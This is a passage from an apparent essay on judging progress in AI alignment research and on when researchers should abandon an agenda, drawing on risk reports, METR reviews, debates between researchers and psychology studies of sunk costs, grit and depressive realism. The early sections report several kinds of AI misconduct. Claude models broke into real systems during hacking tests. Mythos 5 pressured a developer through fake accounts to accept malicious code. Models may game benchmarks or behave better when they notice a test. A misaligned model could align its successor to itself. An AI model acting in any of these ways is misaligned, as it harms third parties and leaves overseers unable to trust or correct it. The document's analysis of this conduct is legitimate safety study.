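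These correlations come from models of early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the negative figure for sycophancy may not hold for models that developers have since trained against it. Newer models have brought other difficulties. Cotra says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the personal site ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research have also saturated, meaning that the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

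### How current models behave

Developers also learn about alignment from what their models do unprompted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real third-party systems during tests of their hacking ability. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned a broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as bad.

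The count of four incidents in 481 million transcripts doesn't measure how often models misbehave when they can, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The incidents are also ambiguous. A model that attacks a target it has been told is simulated is doing its assigned task, unless it had reason to notice that the target was real.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer by applying pressure through fake accounts. The institute and Anthropic agreed that no other model tested was as aggressive and that newer ones behaved better, but they disagreed about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been better at noticing that they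 were being tested, and more tests of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Better training would be progress in alignment research that a colleague could point to, but if the models were better at noticing tests, the improvement is bad news because tests now reveal less.

### What outside reviewers could establish

Company staff have an interest in the answer, so an outside review should be worth more. METR, which tests advanced AI models and assesses the risks they pose, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first it reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), put the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low".

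Risk can be low for several reasons, only some of which reflect well on alignment research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any remaining misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public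 version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues found that the evidence was not enough to show that alignment training works, which is weaker support for pessimism than a finding that it doesn't work. Their conclusion is still uncomfortable for an optimist, because a risk that is low because models' capabilities are limited stays low only while those limits last. In June, METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities, although it thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.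 In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers also have to take much of this on trust. METR's reviewers had extensive access to private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Even the reviewers saw several plausible interpretations of much of that evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to be right or wrong and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have investigators produce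 and publish much more raw evidence. Until they do, alignment researchers outside the companies who say "the evidence" has made them hopeless or hopeful are mostly talking about other people's summaries of it.

### Whether good behaviour now predicts good behaviour later

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried. He explains why with a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that shows how hard different groups expect it to be to make AI safe. At the easy end, the problem is trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine. Further along, it is as hard as the Apollo programme, and then as hard as P versus NP, one of the great problems of computer science. Hubinger thinks that in the steam-engine world, developers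 only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He expects them to manage that, but thinks we have little evidence against the Apollo world.

Hubinger gave two reasons in November 2025. The first is that people can still check what current models do by reading the transcripts, so nobody has yet had to supervise a system whose work is beyond human understanding. The second is that the misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch, since they tend to write their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. Models have become much more capable since then. Anthropic's use of Claude to go through 9.2 million transcripts doesn't by itself refute him, because he had allowed for models that do too much for people to read.

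What makes his case useful as a test of pessimism is that he had written down odds beforehand. Early in 2024 he listed three ways in which models might come to pursue the wrong goals, with a chance that each would be catastrophic:

- 5–10% that predicting text on a large enough scale produces a misaligned agent by itself;
- 10–15% that further training brings out a misaligned character among the many that a model can imitate;
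- 20–25% that training on long tasks in the world, such as running a company, rewards the acquisition of resources and power until the model acts as a coherent agent with goals of its own.

Hubinger has since cut the first figure to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict have remained predictors as they got larger. The second problem has appeared, but in a form that is easy to spot. The third, which he rated highest, had hardly come up, because developers did little training of that kind. He has thus revised his pessimism in response to evidence, but most of what remains concerns the third problem, for which there was no evidence.

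Garriga-Alonso, whose optimism the first section described, replied to him. An aligned model, he argues, can help supervise the next one, which is only slightly smarter than its supervisor and less smart for most of its training. The process would then work like mathematical induction, with today's models as the first step. He cites an experiment in which people with some AI help successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model. In an argument whose form fits Lakatos's account of science, he adds that the older theory of AI risk predicted ruthless optimization from any sufficiently intelligent machine, and that the failure of this prediction should count against the rest of the theory.

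Hubinger grants that the approach may work and that current effort is sufficient for current models, but he worries that the chain from one model to the next could break. People will probably use each model to design its successor, so a misaligned model would not have to seize power itself. It could align the next model to itself and leave the rest to that model. And if capabilities grow exponentially, the gap between successive models keeps widening, so "only slightly smarter" becomes less true with every step.

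Other researchers are divided along similar lines, and some hold both views. In *No, alignment isn't solved* (Transformer, 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with the models, but are still working "on easy mode". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, said that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, and that less effort had gone into them than he had hoped. He too expects many of these methods to fail once models are far more capable than people.

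Much of the dispute is about how likely today's models would be to look well behaved in an Apollo world. Suppose someone thinks that steam-engine and Apollo worlds are equally likely, and that today's models would look well behaved in 90% of steam-engine worlds. If they would also look well behaved in 60% of Apollo worlds, good behaviour raises the probability of a steam-engine world from 50% to 60%. If they would look well behaved in only 20% of Apollo worlds, it rises to 82%. Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger can agree on every observation and still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about what an Apollo world would have looked like in 2025.

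For some pessimists that second figure is close to 90%. Nate Soares of MIRI expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's capabilities suddenly become general and its alignment fails to keep up. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) goes further and says that superintelligence built with anything like current methods should be expected to cause human extinction. A system's behaviour before the turn, good or bad, can't be evidence for or against such a view. The view may be true, but a researcher who holds it has to rely on the theoretical arguments and shouldn't grow more convinced each time a model misbehaves in the news.

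A reader of Hubinger's post made a different complaint, that young fields have no one with the standing to tell them how little they have achieved. He wrote that this is why alchemists and early psychoanalysts were wildly optimistic about their progress, and he estimated that Claude had covered no more than a millionth of the distance to humane values. The historical point is a good one, but no measurement supports the fraction, and the lack of an authority means that pessimists go uncorrected too.

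### Easy problems and flinching

*The Field of AI Alignment* extends the selection argument about Alice and Bob to companies. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly and consults two safety thinkers. One says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's views can be loosely interpreted as allowing racing. The company adopts the second thinker's theory without anyone having to refute the first thinker's.

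Wentworth then adds a psychological explanation. Carol is working on how to learn what a model knows, and notices that the model might tamper with the sensors that researchers use to check it. She briefly wonders how to do without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, recoils and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may explain this by saying that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial progress is useful, or that future AI systems will handle the rest. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't consider the matter again, because her friends treat her work as valuable.

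Kuhn noticed a similar pattern in mature sciences, where a paradigm directs scientists to puzzles they can expect to solve and can cut them off from socially important problems that don't take that form. He thought this focus on solvable puzzles was largely why science advances so fast. Wentworth has to show that alignment can't wait for that kind of advance. He may be right about that and still be wrong about Carol.

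The theory that researchers flinch from the hard part of alignment is hard to test. Wentworth holds that somebody who has flinched will always find another rationalization, so the theory fits both a good reply from Carol and a bad one. He cites a workshop on the puzzle game *Baba Is You* where, by his account, players very reliably assumed away the hard part of a level. But the game's levels are known to have solutions. In alignment, it may be sensible to turn away from a problem after learning that there is no way to approach it yet.

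Some researchers replied that raising a new difficulty tends to win respect in the field, which would be surprising if everyone were avoiding difficulties. They also doubted that Wentworth could argue them out of their agendas one by one. He has said that people usually concede his objections to their agenda but insist that the work is still valuable as part of a larger solution. That reply is sometimes correct and sometimes an excuse. The only way to tell is to ask what the larger solution is and whether anybody is working on the other parts. Critics of the field would have a stronger case if they agreed on what it is missing. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* opens by saying that many people think most safety work misses the hard part, but that there is less agreement about what that part is.

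Wentworth's plan to recruit people with a physicist's skills rests on his impression that they tend to see footholds at once. The plan at least implies a testable prediction that such people, after some years on the hard problems, will produce results that other schools can use. If they do, he will have been right about who can make progress, and not only about other people's motives.

### Progress with the wrong sign

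All of this assumes that progress in alignment, if there is any, does good. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers did much to speed up AI itself over the past decade, and that this has stripped the distinction between alignment and capabilities research of most of its meaning. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers with safety motives developed it at OpenAI and applied it to language models. Their colleagues justified larger models partly by arguing that alignment research needed a model capable enough to discuss human values. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, also recalls that WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, counted as alignment work because looking things up would make it more honest. OpenAI later reused much of WebGPT's code in ChatGPT.

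Ngo's history fits the correlations in *Safetywashing* fairly well. Training a model to please the people who rate its answers raises its score on benchmarks such as MT-Bench, and it also makes the model a better product. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, has argued that ordinary training on good dialogues would have done much the same for ChatGPT. Ngo disputes this, but neither of them can test what would have happened without the method. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is sure that people who keep producing the opposite of their stated aims shouldn't be trusted with great power.

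Ngo especially criticizes the excuse that rapid AI progress now would use up the easy gains and so make later progress slower and safer. Several researchers argued this, each assuming that some other input, such as computing hardware, was the real limit on AI. Others in the community then found reasons to speed up that input as well. Ngo objects that such an argument can justify almost anything, because people can always imagine a worse history in which they had held back. Someone who wants to believe her alignment work is valuable can use it just as easily.

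A researcher persuaded by Ngo may call her work futile when she actually thinks it is harmful. Harm is a stronger reason to stop than futility, and it needs stronger evidence. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) sets out the current version of the argument. Critics say companies need alignment work before they can release a model, so methods that won't scale to superintelligence only bring it closer, and may also prevent the small disasters that would persuade people to pause. Defenders say the work teaches us something about aligning superintelligence, or at least makes the next generation or two of models safe enough to help with the research.

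Halberstadt thinks the debate should guide independent researchers but gives nobody a reason to refuse a job at a leading company, because somebody equally talented and less worried about extinction would take it instead. Ngo's history gives grounds for caution about that argument, since the "somebody else" at rival companies was often another alignment researcher thinking the same thing. Halberstadt admits in a footnote that his argument might also be a reason to work on AI capabilities, and that he has no clear answer to this.

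### Short feedback loops

When progress is hard to see, one response is to choose work where it is easier to see. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, argued for this in "Feedbackloop-first Rationality" (2023). He wrote that hard things are hard largely because their feedback is bad, and that work on preventing human extinction has some of the worst feedback. He proposed that people practise inventing feedback loops, and train their thinking on difficult puzzles with known answers before relying on it where no answers exist.

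Alignment researchers have built feedback loops using "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned so that researchers can test whether they can detect or repair the fault. Hubinger wants more of these, especially for training on long tasks, because he thinks the real danger lies there and ordinary models do not yet show it. He also favours interpretability as a way to keep getting feedback when behaviour stops being informative. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clear that it can avoid thinking about the test, which interpretability might detect. Without experiments like these, researchers can go on believing an appealing theory for a long time because they have no way to test it.

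The objection is that people will do whatever the feedback loop rewards, as Bob did even with excellent feedback. Some who share Wentworth's view concede that a field of Bobs would eventually solve alignment by improving one small thing after another, but say there isn't time. They also think that aligning a superintelligence requires ideas about minds that nobody has had yet, and nobody can build a quick test for an idea they haven't had. The reviewer who doubted that alignment research should aim at one given problem would rely instead on curiosity and well-developed research taste. That may work, but taste takes years to develop and needs something to correct it.

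A short feedback loop is more useful the more closely its quick results track the slow ones. Fifty weekly experiments that each favour an agenda by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 would give a combined ratio of about 11 if they were independent. Usually they aren't, because they all use the same stand-in for the real problem. Suppose there is an even chance that the stand-in resembles a superhuman system. If it does, only a viable agenda can pass its tests. If it doesn't, an unviable agenda passes them just as easily. A researcher who starts out 50% confident in the agenda can then reach at most 67%, however many experiments succeed. To become more confident, she has to test the stand-in itself, for instance by using small models to predict what larger ones will do and checking the predictions once someone trains the larger models.

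## Experiments and career records on persistence and quitting

A researcher can have good measurements and still act on them badly, by staying after the evidence has turned against her agenda or by leaving before it has. Knowing which mistake is more common would help her decide. If most people quit too late, a researcher who has begun to think about leaving is probably overdue, but if most quit too early, she should give the agenda more time. Psychologists have mainly looked for evidence that people quit too late, and they have found it, though less reliably than the effect's fame suggests. Records of scientists' careers offer some evidence of quitting too early.

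### Money that is already gone

A sunk cost is time, money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. The stopping rule leaves it out, but people often let it affect their decisions. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a manager at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it turn out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, compared with between $8 million and $10 million in the other groups. Staw called this escalation of commitment and attributed it to a wish to justify the earlier decision.

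Later attempts to repeat the experiment have found weaker support for its result. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) tested 365 people and found no escalation, since participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's public record of replications lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022 in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. Even where people do escalate, sunk costs need not be the reason. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled earlier studies and compared many other possible causes.

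Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether money already spent affects behaviour when nobody has a bad decision to defend. They sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at a university theatre, charging each at random the full price of $15, or $2 or $7 less. All the buyers held the same tickets, so the price should not have affected how many they used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used 4.1 tickets each, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably. The study used a real purchase, which is rare in the literature, but only 54 buyers remained in the analysis. The early difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that paying more makes people go less. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 one.

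A second experiment in the same paper is closer to research. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the work was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane. When the project was only an employee's suggestion and would cost $1 million, 10 of 60 would have funded it. Sunk costs may not explain the whole gap, because $1 million finishes a $10 million plane in the first version but pays for a much cheaper one in the second. Arkes and Blumer raised the price of the suggested plane to $10 million and got exactly the same answers. That rules out doubts about a cheap plane as an explanation, but the suggested plane then costs ten times as much to complete as the nearly finished one.

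Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success, averaging 41 out of 100 if the company had already invested and 34 if it had not. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because a nearly finished plane could be more likely to succeed than an idea. Any remaining difference is the reverse of demoralization, because spending raised people's hopes without improving the plane's prospects. The sunk cost effect can also occur without inflated hopes. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants exactly how likely a project was to succeed, and they still favoured continuing when money had already gone into it. A researcher may therefore accept a low estimate for her agenda and still continue, and her colleagues would be wrong to take her persistence as a sign of confidence.

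In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 100 comparisons and found an average sunk-cost effect of 0.50 standard deviations. This means that about 69% of people with a sunk cost lean further towards the option they have paid for than the average person without one. For decisions about continuing a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies. Households in Zambia that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more, and most players of a computer treasure hunt ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. Most of the other studies used invented scenarios, often with students, but the few project studies that used other methods found effects that were, if anything, larger. Training in economics made no reliable difference.

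For tickets and similar purchases, the sunk cost effect weakened over time. For projects, it was strongest when the later decision came long after the first investment, possibly because people keep investing in the meantime. That should concern anyone who has spent five years on a research agenda. But Roth and colleagues looked only at money, and researchers mostly invest time. Dilip Soman found a weaker effect for time than for money in experiments from 2001, which Petrov, Chan and colleagues describe in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023).

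These experiments have another limit, which matters more for alignment. When the experimenter has made the project plainly bad, the only possible mistake is to stay. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who study product development, distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one too early. In two experiments with innovation managers, they found that these two kinds of past mistake had different effects on how far a manager escalated the next time. An alignment researcher rarely knows which of the two mistakes she is about to make, because she lacks evidence as clear as being told that a rival already sells a better plane.

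Past effort and spending matter if they produced something that is still useful. Two years of failed experiments may have taught a researcher a good deal about whether the agenda is viable, and her estimate of p should reflect that. She may also have skills, code or equipment that a newcomer lacks. Suppose she and a newcomer both give an agenda a 40% chance of being viable, expect a breakthrough every five years on average if it is, and think that three years remain. If the newcomer needs a year to learn the methods, his chance of a breakthrough in time is 13%, while hers is 18%. The five-point difference comes from her earlier year of training. If a new tool made the training unnecessary, their chances would be equal. The same training could also be a reason to leave, if it would be more useful to another agenda.

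### Deciding by coin toss

The ideal test of whether people in real life quit too late would make some of them quit at random. The economist Steven Levitt came close to this in *Heads or Tails* (2016), for which he invited people struggling with a decision to let a website toss a coin for them. For most questions, heads meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. The website recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, starting in January 2013. "Should I quit my job?" was the most popular of the important questions, with 2,186 tosses. Participants reported what they had done, and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10, after two months and again after six. About 30% also named a friend or relative who could confirm their answers.

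Many participants followed the result of the coin toss. After two months, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made a change than people who got tails. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, the difference was 11 points, and it was the same after six months.

People who made a change were also happier than people who didn't, but the two groups may already have differed in other ways. Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they then did. Since the coin assigned the groups, any difference in average happiness should come from the extra changes it caused. On important decisions, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier after six months. Dividing this by the extra 11% who had changed gives a gain of 2.2 points per change, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.4.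 After two months the estimate was only 0.6, too small to distinguish from zero. Less important decisions, such as dyeing one's hair, had no measurable effect at either point. In the published version, Levitt (2021) adds that people who got heads were also more satisfied with their decisions.

If truly undecided people judged their options correctly, those who changed and those who stayed should end up about equally happy. The result therefore suggests that people wait too long before making big changes. Consistent with this, participants had made fewer changes after two months than they had predicted. Of those who had been certain they would change, fewer than half had done so if the coin came up tails. By six months this reluctance had disappeared.

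The estimated gain from quitting a job was 5.2 points (confidence interval about 0.7 to 9.7), which is hard to believe on a scale from 1 to 10. The calculation divides by the share of decisions the coin changed, and that share was so small (about 7%) and uncertain that the result could be almost anything. For moving house, where the coin changed almost none of the decisions in the first two months, the same calculation gives a gain of 56 points, with a standard error of 451. The pooled figure for important decisions is much more trustworthy than the figure for jobs alone.

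The participants were also an unusual group. They were mostly young, male and well educated, many had come through Levitt's *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and all were willing to consider letting chance settle a serious question. Many never answered the later surveys. Friends' reports suggest that people who had followed the coin were more likely to answer than those who had not (86% against 80% at two months), and Levitt estimates that this accounts for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. He found no sign that happy people answered more often after heads than after tails, which would have been a more serious problem for the main result. But the calculation still assumes that the coin affects happiness only through what people do. Somebody who gets tails and stays in a bad job may feel worse simply because they were told to stay.

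Levitt's study gives an alignment researcher who has been torn for months about leaving a modest reason to think that leaving would make her happier than she expects. It is not evidence about whether her agenda is viable. Levitt's participants were deciding about their own lives, whereas a research agenda can be worth pursuing even if it makes the researcher less happy. The finding does not apply to a colleague who is gloomy about the agenda but sure she wants to stay, because it comes from people who were undecided enough for a coin toss to sway them.

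### Grit, letting go and being torn

People also differ in how readily they quit anything. Psychologists call perseverance and passion for long-term goals "grit", and usually study it as a cause of success. Gale Lucas and colleagues looked for its drawbacks in *When the Going Gets Tough* (2015). In one study, participants had limited time to solve a set of word puzzles, some of them extremely hard. Grittier people spent longer on individual puzzles and so risked not getting through the set. In other studies, grittier people worked harder at a game when they were losing, and were more willing to keep playing at the risk of losing money. They also felt better about the task and expected to do better at it, which partly explained why they persisted.

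If gritty people expect more from a losing game, as that last finding suggests, their optimism comes partly from temperament. A field with years between results may well lose its less gritty members first, and those who remain would then be more hopeful than the evidence warrants. This is a guess, since a laboratory game is very different from a research career. How much persistence hurts also depends on the task. Refusing to skip a puzzle is a mistake when easier puzzles are waiting, but somebody has to work on the hard parts of alignment, and Wentworth complains that hardly anyone in the field does.

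In 2003, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues studied the ability to let go of goals. Their questionnaire asks people how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. It measures goal disengagement, meaning how easily they withdraw effort and commitment, and goal reengagement, meaning how readily they find something else to pursue. Participants included students, older adults and parents of children with cancer. Both tendencies were associated with greater well-being. The parents are the most persuasive case because many of their earlier goals really had become impossible.

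A meta-analysis by Meaghan Barlow and colleagues (2020) found much weaker relationships than this might suggest. Across 31 samples, quality of life had a correlation of 0.08 with disengagement and 0.19 with reengagement. The first figure means that disengagement accounts for less than 1% of the variation in quality of life. In groups at risk of depression, people who disengaged more easily had slightly more depressive symptoms, while in other groups they had fewer. Letting go thus seems to be good for people mainly when they have another goal to pursue, and it may be a warning sign in someone who is already low. The questionnaire measures how people respond when they have to give up a goal, so it can help predict how well a researcher will cope with leaving her agenda, but not whether she should leave it.

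Most people give up a goal gradually. Veronika Brandstätter, Marcus Herrmann and Julia Schüler (2013) describe an "action crisis", in which a person is torn between continuing and giving up after repeated setbacks. They followed people over time and found that those in an action crisis went on to feel worse and value the goal less. Marathon runners who were torn about running marathons had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol and ran a slower race two weeks later.

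Indecision about quitting can distort a researcher's judgment of whether her work is futile. Suppose she has two failed experiments and begins to wonder about leaving. Her indecision makes the agenda look less worthwhile and makes her work worse, which leads to more failures. By the time she decides that the agenda is dead, she has had four or five disappointments, but the later ones reflect her state as much as the agenda. Devaluing a goal may be useful once a person has decided to leave it, because it makes leaving easier, but it does harm when she mistakes it for a discovery about the goal's worth.

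A person can also learn first that a goal is out of reach, become torn as a result, and go on lowering her estimate because she keeps learning. Later work from Brandstätter's group found influence in both directions, so being in an action crisis doesn't show that her pessimism is unfounded. It does affect how much weight her latest opinion deserves. If she already gave the agenda a 10% chance before she was torn, the crisis can't have caused that estimate.

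### Scientists who barely missed a grant

Experiments last hours and goals last months, but deciding when to quit research involves years. The best evidence on that timescale comes from American biomedical science. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores applications for its standard grant, the R01, and mostly funds those that score better than a cut-off. In the period studied, an R01 was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. Two scientists who score just either side of the cut-off are nearly identical on paper, but one gets the grant and the other has an early setback.

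*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed the cut-off for NIH funding with 561 who narrowly cleared it. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application. The two groups did not differ measurably beforehand on any of ten characteristics, including earlier publications, citations and years of experience.

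The setback drove some scientists out of the NIH system. The following year, the share still active was 11 percentage points lower among the near misses, and the gap was about the same after seven years. A second analysis predicted who got funding from which side of the line their score fell on, which removes the influence of other factors that might affect both funding and careers. By that estimate, one near miss caused a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the system over the next ten years.

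The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the near winners, but a larger share of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the near winners. The gap persisted in the following five years. The near misses did this despite initially receiving about $270,000 less NIH money per person. They also caught up with clear winners, whose scores had been well above the line and whose earlier records had been much stronger.

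The near misses still did better when Wang and colleagues adjusted for survivorship. If rejection removes the weakest scientists, the remaining ones will look better on average even if rejection improved nobody. Wang and colleagues therefore removed near winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, which raised the winners' success rate as far as possible. This is a demanding test, and it would mislead only if losing a grant changes who stays in some odder way, for example by keeping in science people who would have left after winning. But the estimates from the second analysis are only just significant, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, and nobody knows what the survivors did differently. New collaborators, topics and institutions did not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that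 the survivors learned something or tried harder, but their data could not show this directly.

It is unclear whether the people who left gave up too early. A score a few points below the line is almost no evidence of a scientist's ability, so anybody who took it as proof that she was not good enough misread it. But some may have left because they couldn't run a laboratory without $1.3 million, which is a good reason. Others may have found work they preferred, since leaving the NIH system is not the same as leaving science. We also can't tell from the later papers of those who stayed how those who left would have done. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) found a related pattern in the Netherlands, where early-career scientists just above a funding line collected more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, partly because those just below applied less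 often for other grants. That looks like discouragement, since applying for a grant costs far less than running a laboratory.

If a funder narrowly rejects an alignment researcher's proposal, she should hardly change her opinion of it or of herself. This doesn't apply to a proposal that every reviewer ranked near the bottom, or to an experiment that clearly failed, because those results are informative. It is also unclear how far the survivors' success would carry over to alignment. Wang and colleagues measured success by citations, which they call an imperfect proxy even in biomedicine, and which in alignment may favour people like Wentworth's Bob.

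### What repeated failures look like

A near miss is a single failure, but most people who eventually succeed fail several times first. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin and colleagues (2019) traced repeated attempts by scientists to win NIH grants, by entrepreneurs to take a company public or sell it at a high price, and by terrorist organizations to carry out attacks that killed someone. In each field, they compared those who eventually succeeded with those who failed and then stopped trying, to see how their failures differed.

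Their model treats an attempt as a set of parts, such as the aims, methods and preliminary data of a grant proposal. After each failure, a person either reuses the best version of a part from recent attempts or makes a new one. Reuse saves time and keeps quality from falling. Whether the person improves depends on how many past attempts they draw on. Above a critical number, each attempt tends to be better than the last and to follow it more quickly. Below that number, the person keeps making new parts without accumulating good ones, and the attempts neither improve nor speed up. Near the critical number, two people who learn in almost the same way can have very different results.

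The records broadly agree with the model. People who later succeeded and people who did not had similar first failures, but by the second failure the first group was already doing better. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared first failures with failures halfway through a series or just before its end. The time between failures also shrank in the group that later succeeded, but showed no such trend in the other.

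This qualifies the near-miss results. If the people who stopped trying had usually been making no progress, many of them may have been right to stop. Trying repeatedly is not enough, since a researcher who takes up a new agenda after every disappointment may work hard without improving. But in a preparadigmatic field she may still be learning which agendas are worth pursuing, and the model doesn't include that kind of improvement.

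The findings are averages over groups that Yin and colleagues could sort only after the outcomes were known, so they give much weaker guidance about one person in the middle of a series of attempts. NIH applicants get a score and can apply again within a year, whereas an alignment researcher may spend two years on one attempt and receive no score that her critics would accept. Suppose she has made three attempts, and the second gap between attempts was shorter than the first. That would happen half the time even if nothing had improved. With four attempts, the chance that the three gaps get successively shorter falls to one in six.

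If half of the researchers on viable agendas showed that pattern, compared with one in six on dead agendas, the likelihood ratio would be 3. That would raise a 30% estimate of viability to 56%, a useful increase. But four attempts at roughly two years each take about eight years, and some researchers don't expect to have that long. She could instead count smaller attempts, such as individual experiments, and would soon have dozens. But their speed would mostly reflect her practice at running experiments, which would make her faster on a dead agenda too.

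## How low mood and exhaustion change judgment

A researcher whose record is too short to judge her agenda by has to rely on her own estimate of it, and she may be making that estimate while exhausted or miserable. If low mood lowered people's estimates by a known amount, she could correct for it. Psychologists have mostly looked for such a bias in people with depression or milder symptoms of it. Depression isn't the same as demoralization, but both involve a loss of hope. The most famous finding in this literature is that people without these symptoms are the biased ones.

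### Depressive realism

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested a theory that depressed people underestimate their influence on events. On each trial, a student chose whether to press a button, and a green light either came on or didn't. Afterwards the student estimated how much control the button had given them over the light. The correct answer is the difference between how often the light comes on after a press and how often it comes on without one. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, the student has no control. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review of this literature on the forum LessWrong, reports a sample of 288 undergraduates, half of them depressed according to a questionnaire.

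The depressed students were surprisingly accurate in all four experiments about how much control they had over the light. If the light came on often or they wanted it to come on, the other students believed they had control when they had none. Psychologists came to call this pattern depressive realism.

A researcher who judges the work futile is making the same kind of estimate, that a good outcome is about as likely without the work as with it. If depressive realism held generally, a depressed researcher's judgment of futility would deserve more weight than a cheerful colleague's confidence.

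Someone who always gives low estimates of control will be right whenever there is none, so a fair test has to include tasks where people do have some control. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), psychiatric patients with major depression underestimated the control they had. When they had none, they were less likely than other people to overestimate it, but largely because they thought they were getting fewer rewards.

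*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) offers a less flattering explanation of the original result. Students were asked to make a flash reappear quickly by pressing the space bar. The computer had fixed the timing in advance, and 76% of the flashes came back quickly whatever the students did. Those with more depressive symptoms claimed somewhat less control, but they also pressed less often. Among students who pressed equally often, mood made no reliable difference. In a second study, which used instructions to change how often people pressed, mood no longer predicted how much control they claimed.

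Someone who presses on nearly every trial sees many successes follow a press but rarely learns what happens without one. The depressed students had a better comparison because they pressed less often. A cheerful person could get the same comparison by deliberately not pressing on some trials. On a task where trying works, though, inactivity would be a handicap, because a person who seldom tries takes longer to discover that it works.

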